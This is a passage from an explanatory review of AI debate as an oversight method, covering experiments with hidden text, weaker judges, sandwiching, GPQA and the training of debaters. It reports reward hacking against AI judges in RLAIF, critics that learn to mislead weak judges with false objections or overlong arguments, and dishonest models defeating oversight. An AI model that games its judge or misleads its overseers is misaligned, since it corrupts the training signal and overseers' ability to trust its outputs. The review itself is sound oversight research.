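The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from different runs. The table shows some invented cases, the second of which comes from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues.

| Procedure | *p*(true) | *p*(false) | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge believes whatever the model says | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge hears one side and is somewhat sceptical | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
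| Judge hears a debate between two copies of the model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

The judge who believes everything may be right most of the time, but a liar does just as well as an honest model, so the score is 0. In the middle case, an honest model does slightly better than a liar. In the debate, if both sides write at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever answer the model has to defend. The judge's probabilities for the two answers then have to add up to 1, so more confidence in the true answer means equally less in the liar's.

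Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge saw each problem in full, but some debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. To avoid infinite scores, the team replaced the logarithms with a formula that simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. On average, the judge gave the true answer a probability of about 81% when alone and about 86% at the best debate score. The gain is small, and the test had too few questions and judges to support firm conclusions.

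The new measure suits debate better than accuracy does, because debate is meant to reward honesty, but it leaves hidden-text tests with the same weak baseline. When both sides write at once, the measure depends only on the judge's confidence in the true answer, so debate still gets credit for every line of the story that reaches the judge. If the model argues for each side equally often, the simplified formula also ranks procedures exactly as the judge's average confidence in the truth would. To separate the effect of debating from the effect of seeing more of the story, an experimenter would have to give another judge the same amount of text without a debate, for instance passages chosen by a search program.

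### When the full text is a rival

Comparing debate with the full-text baseline is fair only if the supervisor could choose to read the text. If the record would take a year to read, the full-text figure is a ceiling, and recovering 62% of the gap would be a considerable achievement. Debate should then be compared with the supervisor's other options, such as a search program, a summary by one model, or simply trusting the model that did the work. The hidden-text studies with model judges rarely include these alternatives, although Kenton and colleagues' self-chosen consultant comes close to the last one.

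Measuring what debate adds for a judge who has already read the document requires comparing a judge who has only the text with one who has both the text and the debate. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues ran that comparison on QuALITY, and neither baseline can substitute for it. The nearest evidence is from Parrish and colleagues' timed experiments, in which people had access to the story and the arguments did not clearly help them.

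Extra material can even distract a judge from the source. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to check summaries of news articles. Its balanced accuracy was 76.9% when it had only the article, and 61.8% when they added a correct summary written by a person, because the judge began to reject true sentences that the human summary did not mention. But on questions with a single right answer, adding that answer to the source material raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points. QuALITY questions also have a single right answer, but a debate includes an argument for the wrong one too, so it is hard to predict whether adding a debate would raise or lower accuracy.

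The missing comparison would also need many questions. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could read the story, so debate could add at most 7.5 points. Reliably detecting a rise to 95.5% would take about a thousand questions in each condition, or fewer if the judge answered the same questions in both. Khan and colleagues used 691 questions in total for their main experiments with model judges. The comparison would be easier and more useful with longer documents, on which judges make more mistakes.

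### The cost of reading and the cost of debating

When all the participants are models, the extra computation that debate requires is easy to estimate. In a simple set-up, each debater rereads the story for each of its three arguments, so the two debaters read 42,000 tokens in total, not counting the transcript. Khan and colleagues also requested three candidates for each of the sixteen drafts so that enough would meet the word limit, for a total of 48 candidates per argument and 288 per debate.

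The estimates below use the list prices that Kumar and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.8, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. They assume every argument reaches the 150-word limit, and leave out instructions, private reasoning and the verdict.

| Procedure | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the story | 7,000 | none | $0.035 |
| Debate with one draft per argument | 45,600 | 1,200 | $0.26 |
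| Debate with 48 candidates per argument, story charged once per argument | 103,200 | 57,600 | $1.96 |
| Debate with 48 candidates per argument, story charged for every candidate | 2,190,000 | 57,600 | $12.39 |

A simple debate costs about seven times as much as reading the story, and the full procedure costs between 56 and 350 times as much. The cheapest version may be nearly as good as the full procedure, since Kenton and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the judge's accuracy when they reduced the number of drafts from four to one.

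Developers who use debate for training would pay these costs only during training, and the finished model could answer questions without a debate. Kenton and colleagues regard training as a major reason to study debate. But a model trained on the verdicts of a judge that reads the text could also answer without a debate, and those verdicts are cheaper and more accurate.

The calculation is different for a human judge, who needs about 22 minutes to read a story and less than four to read a 900-word transcript. Khan and colleagues' judges took longer in practice, spending more than a thousand hours on 6,476 verdicts, or over nine minutes on each. Debate could still save up to 12 minutes per question. At $15 an hour, that is worth about $3, more than the $1.96 for a debate with 48 candidates per argument. The saving disappears if the person has several questions about the same story, because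 they need to read the story only once, while each question needs its own debate. By the third question, reading the story would probably have been quicker.

With longer documents, the judge's time becomes the main constraint. Debate moves the reading from the judge to the debaters without reducing the total, so it is worthwhile only if the judge's time is much more valuable than theirs, as it is when the judge is a person.

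## Whether hidden-text results hold when the gap is one of ability

Debate is worth using only if it helps a judge who would otherwise get the answer wrong. It can help a judge who lacks the story, but that does not show that it helps one who has all the material and cannot work out the answer. Several teams have therefore run debates in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is usually a weaker model or a person who knows less.

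On QuALITY, debate beat both consultancy and the judge answering alone. When nothing is hidden from the judge, only the second result is a reason to use debate, since a judge that does just as well alone doesn't need debaters. So far, debate's advantage over consultancy has held in experiments with ability gaps more often than its advantage over the judge alone has.

### The first debates with nothing hidden

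Before they turned to QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tested debate on ten public question sets, with GPT-4 as both the debaters and the judge. Debate did worse than a single copy of the model on nine of them, and better only on TruthfulQA. For each set, the single model's score was its best across four methods: answering directly, seeing five worked examples first, reasoning step by step, and making a plan before solving. Taking the best of four scores favours the single model, so some of the nine losses may be ties, but debate still showed no general benefit.

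The judge in these runs was as able as the debaters, so the runs tested whether a model can improve its own answers by arguing with itself. Valentine did not think debate's usefulness for oversight depends on whether a model can do this, and he considered a weaker judge much closer to the intended use.

Khan and colleagues tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 as the debaters. On tasks such as MMLU, the debates did not raise Claude 2's accuracy above what it achieved by answering directly. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models. Valentine made a similar point about QuALITY, where debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and gave no clear signal for GPT-3.5. So letting the judge see the material may not be why the Claude 2 runs failed.

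### Weaker judges on mathematics, logic and science

Kenton and colleagues tested ability gaps on a much larger scale, using Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters. Five of their tasks were text questions with nothing hidden: MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA's logic problems, and school mathematics problems in which the judge picked the program that computed the right answer. A sixth task, MMMU, had college-level questions with images.

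Debate beat consultancy on the text tasks. How it compared with the judge answering alone depended on the judge.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

The *p* values give the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues treat anything below 0.05 as significant, but the result for GPT-3.5 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from any procedure, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro is not informative about oversight because it had no disadvantage to overcome. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most relevant judges, and for them debate had a small benefit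 or none.

Both of these judges had gained from debate when the experimenters hid an article from them. In both cases, the debaters were the same model and the debates ran for three rounds. This is the best evidence from 2024 that success with hidden text does not predict success with an ability gap, although the questions also changed.

Debate's advantage over consultancy did carry over to these tasks, but it means less here. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, consultancy made the judge less accurate than it was alone, while debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). Debate did better than consultancy there only because it avoided the harm done by a one-sided adviser.

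The study also tested whether the link Khan and colleagues had found between persuasive debaters and accurate judges held beyond QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues had five debaters of different strength argue against one another, and rated their persuasiveness on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players by their wins and losses. When the judge could not see the article, stronger debaters made it more accurate. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy varied less between them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge without the article depends more on what the debaters tell it.

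One result was more favourable to the theory behind debate. Models were generally better at arguing for the right answer than the wrong one, most clearly on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. This fits the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it would also happen if the judge already knew many of the answers and sided with the truth whatever the debaters wrote.

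### When a critic helps a weaker judge

By 2026, researchers could choose from a much wider range of judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) changed the procedure as well as the models. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree, so neither copy has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. The judge sees the problem, the solution and both copies' speeches, then rules on whether the solution is correct.

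Their consultancy is also a fairer opponent than the usual kind, because the proposer, now without a critic, still defends its own solution.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can check the solutions to both, so the researchers knew when the judge was right.

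They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, that judge is right 70% of the time but never catches a mistake. Macro-F1 treats the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", separately and gives each a score:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "incorrect", a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right solution that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution that it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The judge that accepts every solution gets 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

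The table gives the gains in points, where one point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The percentages are the share of problems each model solved on its own.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Full debate over consultancy | One critique over the solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Grids | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | +17.7 |
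| Grids | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate helped on the first three pairs and made no detectable difference on the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. The last column matters most because it compares a judge who has read a critique with the same judge working from only the problem and the solution. On three pairs, a judge who could see everything still gained 14 points or more from a single critique. Earlier studies had found no comparable gain without hidden text.

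Most of the benefit of debate came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. On the three successful pairs, they accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions with debate than with consultancy, and rejected right solutions about as often. A developer who trains a model on such verdicts would reward fewer mistakes. Rebuttals added nothing, like extra rounds on QuALITY. The benefit does not seem to come from extra computation. When the team gave the judge a second consultant with its own solution on two of the code pairs, the score did not change significantly on one and fell on the other.

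#### The condition for a useful critic

The size of the ability gap does not explain which pairs succeeded. The first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair both had a gap of just under 9 points in problems solved, but only the first Qwen pair benefited. The second Qwen pair had a larger gap, 13 points, and did not benefit.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. They measure the critic's advantage by macro-F1, with the judge seeing only the problem and the solution. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, for example, the judge should work through that input before ruling.

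On the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this kind of checking, even though it could solve more problems. The judges also differed in how often they verified solutions themselves, which the researchers measured in transcripts where the judge had reached the right verdict. The judges on the three successful pairs did so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The small gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B showed a similar but smaller drop. These judges apparently relied on the critic instead of checking for themselves.

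The 2024 results are in some tension with this. Kenton and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict made no difference or lowered its accuracy. They suspected that weak judges ignored the debaters' better reasoning in favour of their own. A judge's own checking may help only once the judge can do it competently. If so, newer models would be better judges of debates, even when they are still weaker than the debaters.

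A hidden-text test comes close by design to meeting both halves of Elasky and colleagues' condition. Debaters who have read the story can tell which answer is right far better than a judge who has not, and the quote checker does part of the judge's checking. Elasky and colleagues warn that their condition does not apply neatly to debates with two assigned sides, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests why debate could do well on QuALITY and unevenly elsewhere. On QuALITY, the experimenter gave the debaters an advantage that the judge could use, and a model that is only stronger than its judge may not have such an advantage.

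The evidence for this condition is thin. Elasky and colleagues call it a well-supported hypothesis within their five pairs and do not claim a general law. A measure unrelated to the outcome would rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten, and the team examined several measures, which makes a chance match more likely. Both halves of the condition held on the same three pairs and failed on the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether either half is enough on its own. The grid puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the critic's advantage from a general difference in ability.

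Part of one gain from debate came from the wording of the judge's instructions. The team originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own work. With simpler instructions, the first Qwen judge did much better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The gain also shrank when the team replaced that judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters.

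| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |

The smaller judge did slightly better with debate than the larger judge did with consultancy. This is roughly what debate is supposed to achieve, and it happened with no text hidden from either judge. The table also shows why studies with strong judges find so little benefit from debate. The larger judge scored almost as well without debate as with it.

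### Unfamiliar facts and false beliefs

A judge can also lack knowledge that the debaters hold in memory rather than in a document they could hand over. Carro and colleagues tested this on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement.

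The team collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, including consultancy, ordinary debate and group discussion. In the ordinary debates, each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The debaters had no story to quote and no quote checker, so the result suggests debate can help people even when they cannot confirm what they read.

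The debate result is still much weaker than the result on QuALITY, where people reached 88%. The percentages match 38 right answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards, the groups were only about nine points apart, and chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in four.

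More confident judgments were again more accurate. When the researchers combined the debate and discussion groups and kept only judgments with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. A similar cut-off on QuALITY had given 94%. With several people's votes combined and weighted by confidence, group accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it.

Eight models judged the same debates. The table shows six of them, without any instruction about what to believe.

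| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by slightly more than GPT-5.2's rose, but the fall was just short of significance. Sonnet also became less accurate after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, went from fairly accurate to about chance. The other two small open models also became less accurate, but not significantly.

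Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. These facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so the models started with high accuracy and debate had little to add. A judge in a hidden-text test starts near 50%, without an initial answer that debate would have to change. High starting accuracy is a reasonable explanation for the lack of gains, but it does not explain why several judges became less accurate.

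The team also instructed judge models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, so that some would start with a mistake the debate could correct. The effects varied widely. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. But a model that follows an instruction to believe something is partly playing a role. The team also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of the variation may reflect which instruction each model gave more weight.

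These experiments come close to the test that Valentine proposed in his reply to Greenblatt, which called for a judge from the GPT-4 family, stronger debaters and no hidden text. The judge, GPT-4o, did not improve. However, Valentine wanted tasks on which the stronger model was far better than the judge, and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, which left little room for such a gap. The Gemini pair in the grid puzzles fits his description better, since the debater solved five times as many puzzles as the judge, and the critic helped in that experiment.

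### Training against a weaker judge

None of these studies trained their models to debate, but debate is mainly meant as a training method. A model that learns to win debates might become more truthful or simply better at fooling the judge, and a study of untrained debaters cannot show which. In hidden-text experiments, training has helped. For example, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on QuALITY questions with two answers, having them defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge became more accurate.

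In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters and hid only each player's private reasoning. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge scores the answers and the trained model learns to produce whatever scores well. Over training, the model tends to learn to produce answers whose flaws the judge misses, so its scores rise while its answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

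The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the competition mathematics problems on its own. The model in training, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In ordinary RLAIF, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether to accept it, and the model's reward was the share of votes to accept.

In the debate version, a second copy of the model also wrote a short critique, and the judge read it and the solver's response before voting. If the solver's share of the votes was *r*, the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. The team trained one set of weights for both roles. They used the correct answers only to measure progress and to train a third model that showed how much better a perfect judge would have done.

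| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Measured by the trained model's accuracy, debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the difference between an ordinary judge and a perfect one. This share is not comparable with the 62% on QuALITY, which is based on the judge's accuracy.

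Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable and the model's accuracy fell, whereas with a critic the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. A developer who has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so training is safer if accuracy stays near its peak than if it falls afterward.

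In the same study, a still weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but an extra round in which the solver replied to the critic could compensate. This is one of the few signs that more rounds help, and it fits the team's earlier suggestion that training might make later rounds more useful.

Some of debate's benefit may come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the team cut the model's learning steps to a quarter of their usual size in debate, and only about half of each batch trained it to write solutions. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary run that learns equally slowly.

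The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques became much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers add such restrictions.

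In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the task. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve nearly all of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The two studies also used different models, problems and training methods. Both found that critics learn to exploit a weak judge if nothing stops them.

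It is harder to study how a trained critic misleads a judge with false objections when the experiment relies on a hidden story. A quote checker can detect an invented quotation, but a judge on a mathematics task has no program that detects false objections. Success in training debaters on QuALITY is therefore weak evidence that a judge could withstand a trained critic in a field where the judge has to check the arguments itself.

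### Why no study isolates the gap

It is tempting to read these results as a comparison between hidden text and ability gaps, but the studies differ in many other ways.

| Study | Questions | Role of the debaters | Judges | Debate compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden text | Short stories | Defend assigned answers | Models and people | Consultancy and the judge alone |
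| Khan and colleagues, nothing hidden | Public question sets | Defend assigned answers | GPT-4 and Claude 2 | A model answering alone |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge | Defend assigned answers | Four models | Consultancy and the judge alone |
| Elasky and colleagues | Code and grid puzzles | Critic chooses whether to agree | Five models | Consultancy and the judge with the solution |
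| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Competition mathematics | Critic gains when the solver loses | One model | Training without a critic |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | Defend assigned statements | People and eight models | The same judge beforehand, and consultancy |

The judges' starting accuracy alone could account for much of the disagreement. Debate could add at most 52 points for GPT-4-Turbo on QuALITY, but only 7 for Gemini 3 Flash on unfamiliar science. An experimenter who compares these results learns as much about the difficulty of the questions as about the kind of gap. Hard questions create a different problem if the debaters can't answer them either, as Khan and colleagues found on GPQA.

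The way debaters get their sides also matters. Debaters with assigned answers sometimes concede, as they did on MMLU. A critic that is free to agree avoids this problem, but it may agree with a wrong solution and leave the judge with no opposing case. Most of the 2026 successes with visible material came from experiments that used critics, while the 2024 studies assigned sides. The newer models were also much more capable, so it is unclear how much the change of procedure contributed.

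The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues knew less about the topics than most of the models did. They may also have been better or worse than the models at following an argument, which the experiment did not measure separately. They could have improved after debate because they learned new facts, which would make their improvement more like the hidden-text results than the results on mathematics or code.

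The closest thing to a controlled comparison uses GPQA questions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested them once with nothing hidden and once with an expert's explanation that only the debaters could see. But the explanation made the debaters more knowledgeable as well as creating an information gap. If debate helped more with the explanation hidden, the reason could be that the judge lacked the explanation or that the debaters now knew enough to argue well. The significance tests also covered groups of tasks, so they do not settle the matter for GPQA alone.

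## Building tests on real capability gaps, and keeping the gap open

An oversight test that hides nothing from the judge needs a judge who can't answer the questions alone, a model that often can, and an independent way to check which answer is right. Researchers have built such tests using human non-experts, weaker models, and questions on which strong models disagree. These tests work only while the models' abilities stay within a certain range, and models keep improving beyond it.

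### A model between two groups of people

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed that researchers practise aligning models that already knew more than some people about some subject. Her main example was health advice from GPT-3, which had learned a great deal about symptoms and remedies. It could therefore probably advise better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to work out how people who knew less than the model could draw out its full knowledge.

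The design became known as sandwiching, because the model sits between two groups of people. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, the non-experts know what they want but can't do the task or check the model's work without help. The model can do the task but may not do it as they wish, and the experts can judge the result reliably. Success is measured by how close the non-experts come to what expert supervision would have achieved. In an example from *AI alignment prize suggestion*, software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and people who can't code then try to train one just as well by some other process.

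Cotra left out tasks such as the board game Go, where a program can determine the winner and nobody has to judge the moves. In the discussion under her post, she endorsed a commenter's condition that the experts stay out of training entirely and only score the outcome. Otherwise the non-experts could get credit for knowledge that the experts had supplied.

The same commenter doubted that sandwiching would be easy. They compared it to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not the business. People have had this problem for centuries, but the commenter still expected an owner with legal training to get a much better contract.

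Another commenter suggested turning capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts. Hidden-text tests withhold the story from the judge, and a reader of the whole story acts as the expert. An experimenter can make this judge an expert in about 20 minutes by handing over the story, but can't do the same for a physicist judging a question about organic chemistry.

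### GPQA as a test of oversight

GPQA, the set of science questions on which Khan and colleagues' debaters seemed to know too little to argue well, comes close to a ready-made sandwiching experiment. David Rein and colleagues released it in late 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside it, who could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on average. *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the experts tested each other's questions and that physicists, for instance, found the chemistry questions really hard.

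| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Skilled non-experts with the web | 34% |
| GPT-4, when the set appeared | 39% |
| Experts in the field | 65% |
| Experts, after discounting problems they identified in retrospect | 74% |

GPT-4 scored between the two groups, as a sandwiching experiment requires, but it was only five points better than the judges, so they had little to learn from it.

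Models have since outscored the experts. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% on 1 September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 within a point of it. Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A score of 95.45% means nine wrong answers.

A current leading model is useless as a weak judge on GPQA because it would get almost everything right alone. But with human judges, GPQA is a better test of oversight today than when it came out, because a physicist in 2026 has no more training in organic chemistry than one in 2023, while the debaters now have enough knowledge to argue.

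An experimenter would still have to measure the baselines again. The answers of the original experts and non-experts decided which questions went into Diamond, so their scores on those questions would overstate the gap between the two groups. The non-experts also searched the web in 2023, before it was full of capable chatbots, so anyone repeating the measurement would have to stop the judges from asking one.

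### The judge who defers

A judge who always believes a model that is right 95% of the time will also score 95%. Such deference may explain an encouraging result from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people who consulted an unreliable chat model did better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts from that experiment and found that, on MMLU, participants did best when they exchanged no messages with the model. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. A person and a model can outscore either one alone this way, even if the person never catches the model in a mistake. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY,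 where the time limit kept people from finishing the story, so they seldom knew the answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own tests on questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that few people speak. In a preliminary experiment with 192 participants, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often (p = 0.003). People who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model alone. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and half of them also had research questions written by the model. These questions made no overall difference. Participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

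The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), states that its authors knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight procedure had beaten human judges who simply consulted a leading modern model that picked its own answer. The paper tried simple procedures and did not test a debate of several rounds, but a real supervisor would care about how a procedure compares with consulting a model.

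Relying on a model's natural mistakes keeps a test realistic but provides few cases, because a model that is 95% accurate makes only about 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers. Hidden-text tests avoid this problem by assigning a false answer to one side of every debate. Researchers can do the same with GPQA, though the debater on the wrong side may concede.

### Questions on which strong models disagree

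Experimenters can collect many more natural mistakes by choosing only questions that divide two strong models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put expert-level questions to two models and kept those that exactly one of them answered correctly. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. This left 620 cases from GPQA, the larger SuperGPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Neither side had a hidden document, and each strong model defended an answer it had reached by itself.

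Jiang and colleagues define the gap by solo accuracy, the share of questions each model gets right without help. They assume accuracy rises with capability and require the judge to score below at least one of the two strong models, or below both in a stricter version. On the selected questions, the judges scored between 11% and 26% alone, and the strong models between 31% and 69%.

These figures make the gap look clearer than it is. Exactly one of the two strong models is right on every question, so their scores must average 50% whatever their ability. The unaided judge chose among all the options, but a judge who had heard from the strong models was in practice choosing between two answers and would score about 50% by guessing. A rise from 20% to 50% would therefore not show that the judge had learned anything beyond which two answers to consider.

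Debate did poorly. Averaged over all the conditions, the judges were right 49.2% of the time after a debate, 57.0% after reading independent explanations from the two models, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution, Jiang and colleagues' own procedure. In disagreement resolution, the two models try to find the truth together. On each turn they look for the crux, the disputed step on which their answers depend, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.

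The procedure beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, but it leaves the judge with almost nothing to do. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The accuracy of such a judge is roughly

(share of cases in which both models end on the truth) + *q* × (share in which they still disagree)

where *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right side of an open disagreement. If 4% of cases stay open, a perfect judge (*q* = 1) beats a coin (*q* = 0.5) by two percentage points. Always trusting the better of the two models would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly more than the procedure did, although an overseer without the answers might not know which model that was. Jiang and colleagues state that they assume honest models, and that a dishonest one could defeat either procedure. Their experiment has a real gap in ability, then,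 but it mostly measures whether two well-meaning models can sort out their differences.

In their data, the two judges had exactly the same solo accuracy on the GPQA questions that divided GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. This comparison is valuable to anyone who builds such tests.

| Judge | Alone | After debate | After disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
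| Gemma-3-4B | 22.8% | 46.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o-mini benefited considerably from the debates and Gemma-3-4B did not benefit at all, even though these judges are equally weak by the definition of the gap. Answering a question and following an argument about it are different abilities, and solo accuracy measures only the first. For this reason alone, two experiments with the same measured gap can give opposite results.

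### General rankings and ratings

Experimenters can also choose judges by their rank on public leaderboards, as Carro and colleagues did. A general ranking reflects more than a model's accuracy when it works alone, perhaps including how well it resists persuasion. But the ranking can show a gap that doesn't exist on the particular questions used. In their study, Gemini 3 Flash ranked below the debaters but could already answer 93% of the questions correctly before the debates.

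Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to connect general standing to success at particular kinds of supervision. They treated supervision as a game between a guard, which tries to catch something, and an opponent that tries to get past it. In debate, the judge is the guard. Every model played both roles against the others, and its wins and losses gave it a separate Elo rating for each role. On this scale, the guard's chance of winning is

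*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the number of points by which the opponent's rating exceeds the guard's. If the guard is 400 points behind, *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. If it is 200 points behind, *p* is about 24%, and if the two are level, it is 50%.

These are ratings for one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They propose that a model's game rating stays flat until its general rating reaches the level needed to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and goes flat again once the model plays as well as the game allows. A general lead of 400 points might therefore become a lead of 200 in one game and none in another.

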